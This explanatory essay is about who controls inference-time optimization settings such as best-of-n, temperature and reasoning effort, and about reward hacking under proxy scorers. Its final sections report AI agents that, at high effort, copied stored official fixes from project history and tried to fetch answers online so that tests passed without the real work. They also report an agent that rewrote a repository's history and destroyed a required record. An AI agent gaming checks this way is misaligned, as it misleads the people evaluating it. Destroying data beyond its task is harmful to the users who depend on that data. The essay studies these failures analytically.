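# Who should control how hard a deployed AI system optimizes

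## The settings, the parties and the forms of control

An inference-time setting is a value that someone chooses for running a trained AI model. It changes the model's output without changing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Common settings control how many candidate answers a system generates and scores, how deep it searches, how much text it may generate while working towards an answer, and how randomly it chooses words. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, credit extra computation at inference time with much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning.

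Several of these settings also raise the optimization pressure on a system, meaning how strongly its output tends toward a high score on some measure, compared with what the model would produce without selection. The same trained model can therefore be a quick drafting aid in one product and search persistently for high-scoring answers in another. Someone decides how it will be used, even if only by leaving a setting blank. That may be the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, the person typing the request or, in principle, a public authority.

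A travel company might answer refund requests with an assistant built on another firm's language model. A customer writes that the airline has cancelled a flight and asks for a refund. The assistant drafts eight replies, a second program (the scorer) predicts how satisfied the customer would be with each, and the company's system sends the reply with the highest prediction. The scorer does not predict accuracy, so the chosen reply may be wrong.

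### What the settings do

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Training determines the scores. The settings apply after scoring and control how the software turns scores into a choice, how much text it generates, and which of several texts it keeps.

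Temperature, written T, governs the first of these. If z is a token's score, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(z/T):

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

If a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are exp(2/T) to 1, where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model picks that token 88% of the time. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 98%, and doubling it to 2 lowers it to 73%. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that sending T towards 0 means always taking the top token, while very high values make all tokens almost equally probable. A low temperature pushes hard towards the text that the model rates most probable, but that is an odd target. In machine translation, researchers who searched exactly for the most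 probable output often got back an empty one.

Best-of-n works on whole answers. The system generates n candidates, rates each with a scoring function v, and returns the one with the highest score. The refund assistant is a best-of-8 system. The scoring function can be a test that runs a piece of code, a checker for mathematical proofs or, where no such check exists, another trained model. With a large n, the effect can be comparable to that of further training. Welleck and colleagues cite an experiment in which picking the best of 1,024 candidates, as rated by a model of human preferences, gave results competitive with those of a model trained on such preferences. The computation required grows roughly in line with n.

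Search applies the same idea to unfinished answers. The system proposes several next steps, scores the partial results and continues from the promising ones. Search depth is the number of steps it explores. If the refund assistant had three possible moves at every step (apologize, ask for the booking number, offer a voucher), a search of depth one would compare 3 openings, and a search of depth three would compare up to 27 sequences. Xia and colleagues report that performance tends to rise with search breadth and depth and then level off.

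Reasoning effort is a setting on models that generate intermediate text before the visible answer. OpenAI's guide for programmers lists levels from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though few models accept all of them. At low effort the refund assistant might answer from the customer's message alone; at high effort it might first look up the fare rules and compare dates. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lower effort also leads to fewer and terser tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a booking database. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor. A rule that capped effort at "medium" would therefore allow different amounts of computation on different models.

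A token budget limits the tokens that a model may process or produce on a task. If the travel company allows 2,000 tokens per draft, eight drafts can use at most 16,000. Some budgets are only advisory, so the model can exceed them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the system inserts into the text the model receives, so that the model can pace its work. In its example, a model auditing a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 5,000, then 6,800, then 7,200, and finishes with 81,000 left. A separate limit on each response cuts the text off when it is reached.

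How much a token budget matters depends on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises and estimates the longest task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model when testers raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI also notes that the same budget can be used for one long attempt or several short ones, so a token count alone doesn't show how a system searched.

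The settings also interfere with one another, so whoever controls one can undo a choice that someone else made with another. Best-of-n needs candidates that differ, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) notes that systems often get this variety by adjusting the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the refund assistant would in principle write the same reply eight times, and the scorer would have nothing to choose between. If reasoning effort is high and the output limit is tight, the model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer.

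### The parties

Four parties could control these settings. The developer trains the model and, if it keeps the weights private, also runs it for others. The deployer, here the travel company, is the business that builds the model into a product or process. European law defines "deployer" more narrowly. The user, here the customer with the cancelled flight, is the person or firm that gives the deployed system its tasks. A regulator is a public authority that can make rules binding the other three.

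One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is a developer when it sells access to its GPT models to a travel company, and both developer and deployer when it runs ChatGPT. A developer that instead publishes its model's weights hands all technical control of the settings to whoever downloads and runs the model.

With a closed model, a deployer's control over a setting depends on where that setting acts. Temperature works on token scores inside the developer's servers, so a deployer can change it only if the developer offers a field for it. Welleck and colleagues observe that developers increasingly withhold the probabilities that outsiders would need to build such controls themselves. Best-of-n requires no access to the model's internals, so the travel company can send the same request eight times and score the replies on its own machines. When OpenAI dropped the parameter for multiple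 candidates from its newer programming interface, it told customers to make separate requests instead. A developer could make best-of-n expensive or forbid it by contract, but it would struggle to stop a paying customer from using it.

### Forms of control

A party can control a setting in several ways. One is to fix the value so that nobody else can change it. Anthropic did this with temperature on Claude Opus 4.7. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, any temperature a customer sends to the model has no effect.

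Choosing the default, the value that applies when nobody picks another, is formally a weaker power. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Google strongly recommends leaving temperature at its default of 1.0, but customers can still change it. In practice, the default determines the setting for everyone who doesn't check it. Anthropic set the default effort for Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", down from "high" in earlier Opus models, so a deployer that had never touched the setting got one level less effort after switching to the new model.

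A ceiling is the highest value allowed and a floor the lowest. One party can set a ceiling while another chooses a level beneath it. Anthropic lets an organization cap the effort level for each model while its members choose their own level within the cap. If the organization lowers the cap below a member's current choice, the member's next message runs at the new maximum. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows how the builder of an agent (a system that carries out many steps unattended) can set an enforced ceiling on spending in each session. Floors are less familiar, but OpenAI sets one for GPT-6.2 Astra by rejecting requests with a reasoning effort of "none".

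A party that offers a range sets both a floor and a ceiling, and decides how finely others can choose between them. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash: low, medium and high. A deployer therefore cannot choose a level between medium and high.

A party can also leave the value to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes models that determine, for each request, whether to reason and how much, with the effort level as soft guidance. No person picks the amount, but the developer still has a good deal of influence over it because its training produced the model's habits. The user has a little influence too, since a phrase such as "Please think hard before responding" in a message tends to increase reasoning.

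The remaining form, requiring disclosure or logs, lets someone find out what the value was but gives them no power over it. OpenAI hides the text of a model's reasoning from its customers but reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic's task budgets give the model an advisory countdown of its remaining balance but leave that figure out of the response to the customer, so a deployer that wants it has to add up the usage itself. AISI argues for disclosure in testing because, it says, nobody can interpret an agent's capability score without knowing the budget behind it.

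These powers are separable, so different parties can hold them over the same setting. The table shows who holds each power for the refund assistant, assuming the travel company rents a closed model with adjustable temperature and effort.

| Setting | Default | Limits | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Developer: 1.0 | Developer, through the permitted range | 1.0, because the travel company left it alone |
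| Number of drafts | One reply per request | Travel company, through what it will pay | Travel company: eight |
| Reasoning effort | Developer: medium | Developer, through the list of levels | Travel company: low, with the exact amount left to the model |
| Tokens per draft | Developer: the model's maximum | Developer's maximum, then the travel company's lower cap | Up to 2,000, depending on the draft |

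The travel company also chose the scorer, which determines how the eight drafts are judged but is not a setting of the model. The developer may not know that the scorer exists, because the traffic it sees looks like eight similar requests.

The table does not include the customer. A customer who knows to do so could ask the assistant to think hard, but cannot ask for fewer drafts or a different scorer, and sees one reply without being told that there were seven others. The table also omits regulators, which have a role only if a rule gives them one. A regulator could cap the number of drafts, but would then have to judge what number suits a refund desk. It could also let the travel company choose the number and require a log of the drafts, their scores and the settings. Without that log, someone investigating a false promise of a refund could not tell whether the model usually made that promise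 or made it in only one of eight drafts, which the scorer then selected.

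## What it means to optimize harder

When the travel company raises its refund assistant from eight drafts to sixteen, it changes which drafts reach customers, but not the model or the chance that any single draft contains a mistake. We can measure that change by comparing the distribution of replies the model produces without selection with the distribution customers receive. A setting raises optimization pressure if turning it up both raises the average score of the delivered replies and moves their distribution further from the model's own. Scrambling the words of every reply would not qualify, because it would move the distribution a long way without raising the average score.

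### Distance from the unselected model

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply y, divide its probability after selection by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average over the replies that selection delivers:

KL = Σ p_selected(y) · log[ p_selected(y) / p_model(y) ], with the sum running over all replies y.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of zero means that selection changed nothing.

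For best-of-n, the standard formula follows from a short argument. Rank every possible reply by its score and let u be a reply's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An unselected draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n drafts falls below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that factor is

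log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.24 at n = 512. This means a reply from a best-of-4 system is typically about 1.9 times as probable as it was before selection, and the factor rises to about 6 for best-of-16 and about 190 for best-of-512. The factor can never exceed n, because a reply has to be among the n drafts to be selected.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n becomes, selection can at most deliver the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the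 n drafts are unlikely to include repeats. Refund letters of several paragraphs usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers don't.

Now suppose that 1 draft in 100 promises the customer money they are not owed, and that the scorer, which predicts satisfaction, ranks those drafts above all the honest ones. The company sends a false promise whenever at least one of its n drafts contains one. The probability that all n drafts are honest is 0.99^n, so the probability of sending a false promise is 1 − 0.99^n.

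| Drafts (n) | Distance from the model (nats) | Chance that the sent reply outscores a fresh draft | Chance of sending a false promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 47% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% | 99% |

The third column is n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues show is the most that best-of-n can achieve in such a comparison. Going from 16 drafts to 512 raises that maximum by six percentage points, but it also raises the chance of a false promise from 15% to 99%.

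A large n can help or harm, depending on the scorer. If the company switched to a scorer that ranked drafts with false promises last, it would send a false promise only when every draft contained one. Going from one draft to two would then cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, whereas the same change doubles the rate with the satisfaction scorer.

Search can raise optimization pressure faster than best-of-n for the same amount of generated text. Suppose the assistant writes its reply in three parts and picks the best of eight versions of each part before going on. It generates no more text than eight full drafts would take, but the divergences of the three choices add up, so the total can reach 3.6 nats, three times the 1.20 nats for best-of-eight. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with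 an n ten times smaller. A larger token budget raises the pressure only if the system spends the extra tokens on more candidates or a deeper search. Reasoning effort involves no explicit scorer, so the formula does not apply to it.

### The winner's curse and the hacking threshold

In an auction where nobody knows an item's true worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and so tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. The scorer's output is a proxy, a computable stand-in for the true objective, and it is too high for some answers and too low for others. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, so it favours answers the scorer has overrated, and the overestimate is likely to grow with the number of candidates.

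Experimenters had already seen the effect in language models, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Cobbe and colleagues found it in 2021 when they used a learned checker to select solutions to mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with an imperfect scorer, the true quality of the best-of-n answer first improves and then drops as n grows.

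Khalaf and colleagues define the turning point, or hacking threshold, for any setting that raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence from the original model when turned up. The threshold is the value of that setting beyond which the expected true reward is lower than at the threshold itself, even though the proxy score and the divergence keep rising.

The refund assistant shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose an honest reply is worth its position in the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 0.99, and a false promise, which always ranks in the top hundredth, is worth -1. The average value is 0.48 with one draft, rises to 0.74 at the threshold of six drafts, and then falls. From 28 drafts on, the company does worse than with one. If a false promise is worth -10 instead, with the same model and scorer, the best number of drafts is two.

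The main theorem in Khalaf and colleagues' paper is that expected true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. That leaves four possible shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall (hacking), and a fall followed by a rise. For smooth rewards, the shape depends on the two ends of the scorer's ranking. Hacking occurs when a higher score means better quality near the bottom of the ranking and worse quality near the top.

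The theorem requires that the candidates are independent draws from one fixed model, that no two answers get the same score, and that scores can be converted into positions between 0 and 1, as above. It also requires that turning the setting up shifts probability steadily towards higher-scoring answers, which best-of-n does, and that the true reward is bounded.

That last condition is too weak for the conclusion. Suppose an answer has a true value of 1 if it lies between the 37th and 90th percentiles of the scorer's ranking or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.53 with one draft, 0.68 with three, 0.05 with fifty and 0.99 with five thousand, so it changes direction twice. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the setting. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the scorer's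 ranking rises. That is plausible for many scorers, but somebody has to check it for each one.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, finds the peak when there is only one. It takes a set of answers, each with a proxy score and a true reward. It converts the proxy scores into percentiles and solves for the n at which a slight increase would leave expected true reward unchanged. It doesn't need access to the model, but it needs some true rewards for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger and more expensive scorer, in which case the calibration is only as accurate as that scorer. For the refund assistant, the obvious source is staff who look up what each customer was owed.

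In one test, the team used a scorer that was accurate except on its top-rated answers. They compared ordinary best-of-n, which always takes the highest-scoring candidate, with a tuned version of soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors higher-scoring candidates. Even when the fault affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the tuned method's expected reward was 10% higher, starting at about 50 candidates. In a second test, the team trained small scorers on preferences from a larger scoring model, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With some of these scorers, the true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger. When a scorer was always at odds with the true reward, it was best not to select by score at all.

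A scorer can look good in ordinary testing and still fail in this way. In the refund example, the scorer is wrong only when it compares a false promise with an honest reply. Only about 2% of random pairs require that comparison, so it would score 98% in a test on random pairs, yet at 512 drafts it selects a false promise 99% of the time. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure scorers by this pairwise error. They prove that if the error is small and n is properly tuned, no other way of selecting among samples produces answers that win more often against those the model gives without selection. Earlier theory found best-of-n inferior to more complicated methods, but judged them by average true reward. In both analyses, too large an n leads to hacking. On this evidence, best-of-n is a sound method if someone can tune n.

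### How far accuracy falls in practice

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on tasks with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a scorer that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human preferences picked one. Temperature stayed at 1.0 throughout, so the differences came from the number of answers generated. The true objective was a correct final answer.

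On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. With two other small scorers, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem about three people's laundry, the scorer placed a wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates. The answer worked through four numbered steps but took half of the wrong person's load and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. For another problem, the scorer placed a short correct answer 976th. Part of the measured loss in accuracy seems to come from formatting, because many high-scoring answers left out the required marker before the final number. A user who only wanted the number might not mind that, so the fall in accuracy probably overstates the fall in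 useful answers.

The paper's remedy, called caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the scorer's internal representation of the model's typical answers. The method then subtracts a penalty in proportion to the prediction error, because a poorly predicted answer is probably unlike those the scorer rates reliably. Training this network requires example questions but no human ratings.

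| Accuracy at n = 512 (peak in brackets) | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

Caution recovers nearly all of the loss on GSM8K, whose training questions the second network had seen. On BigBench-Hard it recovers a good part of the loss but ends well below the peak. The best results there came from ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer, which suggests that the scorer's judgments did more harm than good on those tasks. Someone must also choose the penalty's strength. On GSM8K, a weak penalty (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) gave 72.5% at n = 512, and a strong one (0.8) gave 81.0%.

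The model and the scorers are small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. But they still show that the same model and scorer, at the same n, can lose eight points on one set of questions and almost everything on another.

### Temperature and exact checkers

Temperature is the easiest setting to mistake for optimization pressure. Lowering it pushes the output towards the model's most probable text, but not towards a higher score on the proxy for quality. A refund assistant that writes one draft at a temperature of zero sends that draft regardless of the satisfaction score it would get.

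Temperature does change how much pressure the other settings exert, since selection needs drafts that differ. At a high temperature the drafts vary more, and the pool may include more of the odd ones that a scorer misjudges. If a higher temperature raised the share of false promises from 1% to 3%, the chance of sending one at n = 16 would rise from 15% to 39%. A limit on n alone would miss that. (Soft best-of-n also has a "temperature", but it acts on the scores of finished answers and not on tokens. Lowering that one does raise the pressure, because it makes the top-scoring candidate more likely to win.)

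A program that verifies formal proofs is an exact checker. It accepts only valid proofs, so one that passes is equally sound whether it was the first candidate or the millionth. Compute limits how many candidates a system can generate. The remaining risk is that someone stated the wrong theorem, which more search makes worse only if that theorem is easier to prove than the intended one.

Most work has no such checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that the checks available in programming and general reasoning are language models acting as judges and unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. Both pass some wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 10% of attempts, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. In every hundred attempts, about 10 correct and 4.5 wrong programs pass, so a passing program is right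 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that at least one program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be right. On a harder task that the model solves in 1% of attempts, a passing program is right only 17% of the time. An imperfect pass-or-fail check therefore limits accuracy, whereas a graded score can lower accuracy as n grows.

Khattar and colleagues compared an exact checker with faulty ones in simulations where a robot arm had to move objects without touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, the checker simulated each of them, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The exact checker used the same physics as the simulated world. The faulty ones were deliberately given either noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects or an arm that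 responded too strongly or too weakly.

Across all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 with the exact checker raised the share of runs that finished safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty checkers, the same increase still helped a little on average, raising safe completion to 47.0% and cutting violations to 9.1%. The reversals occurred in particular tasks, which were selected because they showed the effect most clearly. In one group of tasks near human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. An operator who looked only at the average would have concluded that 75 candidates was a safe setting.

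Even the exact checker left some violations, in part because progress on the task could outweigh a violation in the combined score. Discarding every movement that the checker predicts to be unsafe still leaves violations when the checker uses noisy positions. In a test of this rule on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, the number of decisions that ended in an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the checker predicted to be safe, and no rule that relies only on the checker's predictions can remove those.

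Soft selection helped more, though the best degree of softness depended on the fault. With 75 candidates and an under-responsive arm, fairly sharp selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With noisy positions, much softer selection worked best and raised safe completion by about one point.

### Quantilizers

Soft selection doesn't guarantee a limit on how much harm can get through. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top tenth.

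A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline. If 1% of the refund assistant's drafts contain a false promise and each false promise costs the company $400, the baseline is $4 per reply. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most $40 per reply, however flawed the scorer is.

Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because it can make a reply at most n times as probable. A quantilizer's bound, however, does not grow with the number of drafts. If the company draws 512 drafts and sends a random one from the top 51, it sends a false promise about 10% of the time, compared with 99% under best-of-512. But the reply it sends scores lower, on average at the 95th percentile of the scorer's ranking instead of above the 99th. With a quantilizer, q determines how hard the system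 optimizes, so capping the number of drafts would serve little purpose.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the baseline. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formalizes it by splitting the true objective into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and its average over the base distribution is no worse than −k, then the quantilizer's expected loss from it is at most k/q. The bound is therefore useful only if the base distribution is already fairly safe and someone knows roughly how safe, because even a rare catastrophe may be unacceptable if it becomes ten times as likely.

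The quantilizer's guarantee also requires that the hidden part can only do harm. If the hidden part can be positive without limit, large benefits may cancel out large losses in an average that looks harmless, and choosing the top tenth by score might keep the losses and drop the benefits. Carey proves that the quantilizer then has no guarantee, and that imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee.

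Carey also tested the rule on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a deliberately misleading score. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximize the score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long tasks are a concern partly because the factor 1/q can apply again at every step. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a given sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as probable as it would be without quantilizing. A value of q that suits writing a single refund letter may be far too small for handling a whole claim.

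### Who can find the safe value

The number of drafts is a weak indicator of risk by itself, because the safe value depends on the scorer, the task and how serious a mistake would be. A single ceiling on n across all products would restrict proof search with no gain in safety. A ceiling of eight would still let the refund desk exceed its best value, which was six drafts in one version of the example and two in the other.

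Finding the safe value requires knowing the true outcomes of the answers that the scorer ranks highest, and a random sample of drafts contains few of these. If the travel company's staff checked 200 unselected drafts, they would expect to find two false promises, compared with about 95 in 200 replies that the system had sent at n = 64. The useful data are therefore the selected replies and the records of what each customer was owed. The travel company has both, but the developer has them only if it also runs the product. A customer knows about one case at most, and a regulator sees only what it can require others to hand over.

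The developer does know when the model is about to change, though the travel company may not. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong answers that get past a fixed check, and advises operators to remeasure a checker's errors whenever the model changes. It also warns that adding language-model judges that share blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. If a new version of the refund model made false promises in 2% of drafts instead of 1%, the company's error rate at eight drafts would rise from 8% to 15% with no change to its settings.

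The travel company can measure the errors, which is a reason to give it control over n, but it might not check for them. The satisfaction scores on its dashboard would go up as the false promises increased.

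## What a higher reasoning effort changes

Reasoning effort is the setting most people now encounter. It involves no explicit scorer, so raising it counts as optimization pressure only if the replies then score higher on some other measure. The best candidate for that measure is the reward the developer used in training.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how some developers build effort levels into the same process. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, loses reward in training if it exceeds a token budget for the problem. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. If a high value means a low penalty, as seems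 likely, the model has learned at that setting to keep working for whatever further reward it can get. The extra effort then goes toward raising the grader's score, which is a proxy for what the developers want. Qwen3's software instead interrupts the reasoning at a limit, so the same effort label can refer to different mechanisms in different models.

OpenAI's alignment blog reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. A higher reasoning effort could lead to more of this reasoning, or it could give the models more chances to reconsider it.

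### Tasks gained and lost

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported running eight models at three to five effort levels each. Four were closed models (GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5) and four had open weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They kept the tasks, instructions and surrounding software the same across effort levels. Two of the four benchmarks required a single answer: AIME 2026, with 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. The other two had the model work as an agent on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 repairs to real software from SWE-Bench Pro.

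More reasoning effort usually helped. GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy on AIME rose from 75.7% at "low" to 96.7% at "xhigh" (extra high), and its success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. But there were exceptions, such as Inkling, which did best on Terminal-Bench with reasoning switched off, scoring 42.7% compared with 37.1% at its maximum effort.

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort level that it solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6-sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. An overall improvement can hide such losses. Between low and medium effort, Inkling gained a net 16 questions on GPQA but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved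 at low effort.

Chance could explain much of this, because the team could run each agentic task only once at each level. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving every task at both of two levels. It would solve a given task at the first level and fail it at the second 16% of the time. Over 89 tasks, it would appear to lose about 14 tasks and gain about 14 others with no change in ability.

As a check, Sun and colleagues analyzed runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between "high" and "xhigh". They concede that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, so higher effort may not make any particular task harder. But a user gets a single run, and paying for higher effort doesn't guarantee success on a task that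 lower effort would have completed.

### Paying for effort

Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more effort could not improve the success rate. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Reasoning tokens account for only part of that increase. The model also made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and an agent resends its growing history with every call. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs by increasing the number of calls. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning. Limiting reasoning tokens alone would therefore be a poor way to limit computation.

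Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, a term from a 1973 paper by the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni for a good or service whose value the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, but the owner never learns whether cleaning the old part would have been enough. Likewise, a successful run at high effort shows that the model solved the task, but not that a lower level would have failed. The user would have to pay for a second run to find out. Developers gain from any excess because they bill for reasoning tokens, and many of them hide the reasoning text.

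The argument is strongest for one-off tasks. A customer with one cancelled flight has nothing to compare, but a travel company that handles thousands of refund requests could run 200 of them at two effort levels and check the replies against its booking records. It would then know what the higher level is worth on average, though not for any single request. Sun and colleagues want developers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls, which would help both kinds of buyer.

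All but one of the paper's authors list an affiliation with Together AI, a company that sells computation on open-weight models, and Sun did the work as an intern there. The open-weight models in the tests ran mainly on its service. The finding that customers overspend goes against the company's interest in selling tokens, but the call for verifiable charges would probably burden competitors that sell closed models the most.

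### A different way of solving the task

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, each task's files include the project's history, which can contain the fix that the project's programmers later made. GPT-5.6-sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks (7 of 44) at low effort and on 75.0% (33 of 44) at "xhigh". On one task, with reasoning off, it worked out a solution from the description and the code. At "xhigh" it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, overwrote its own file with it and confirmed that the two matched. Both runs passed, but the first cost $0.19 and the second cost $1.00.

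The team then removed the history and restricted network access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at "xhigh", but the new environment rejected these attempts. The table compares success at each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels; GLM-5.2's lowest is "high".

| Tasks solved, lowest → highest level | Original SWE-Bench Pro | Corrected version |
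|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

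The average gain from the extra effort falls from 26 percentage points to 8. With 44 tasks and one run each, a single task moves a result by 2.3 points, so any one row is imprecise. But at the highest effort level, all eight models solved fewer tasks in the corrected version, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them.

Whether reading the stored repair is a problem depends on what the task is for. A software company would want its agent to find an existing repair and use it. But someone measuring a model's programming ability, or buying a repair for a fault that nobody has fixed yet, would draw the wrong conclusion from the score. At high effort, the model more often passed the tests without doing the work they were supposed to measure, as one would expect from optimization pressure.

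Agents also checked their own work more at high effort, which didn't always help. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. The lower-effort run passed. The maximum-effort run checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and destroyed a record that the task required it to keep.

### Starting low

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose running every task at the lowest reasoning level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. They call this naïve laddering. It matched or beat the highest level on every benchmark, but this was guaranteed because they reconstructed its results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the lowest-level or the highest-level run passed.

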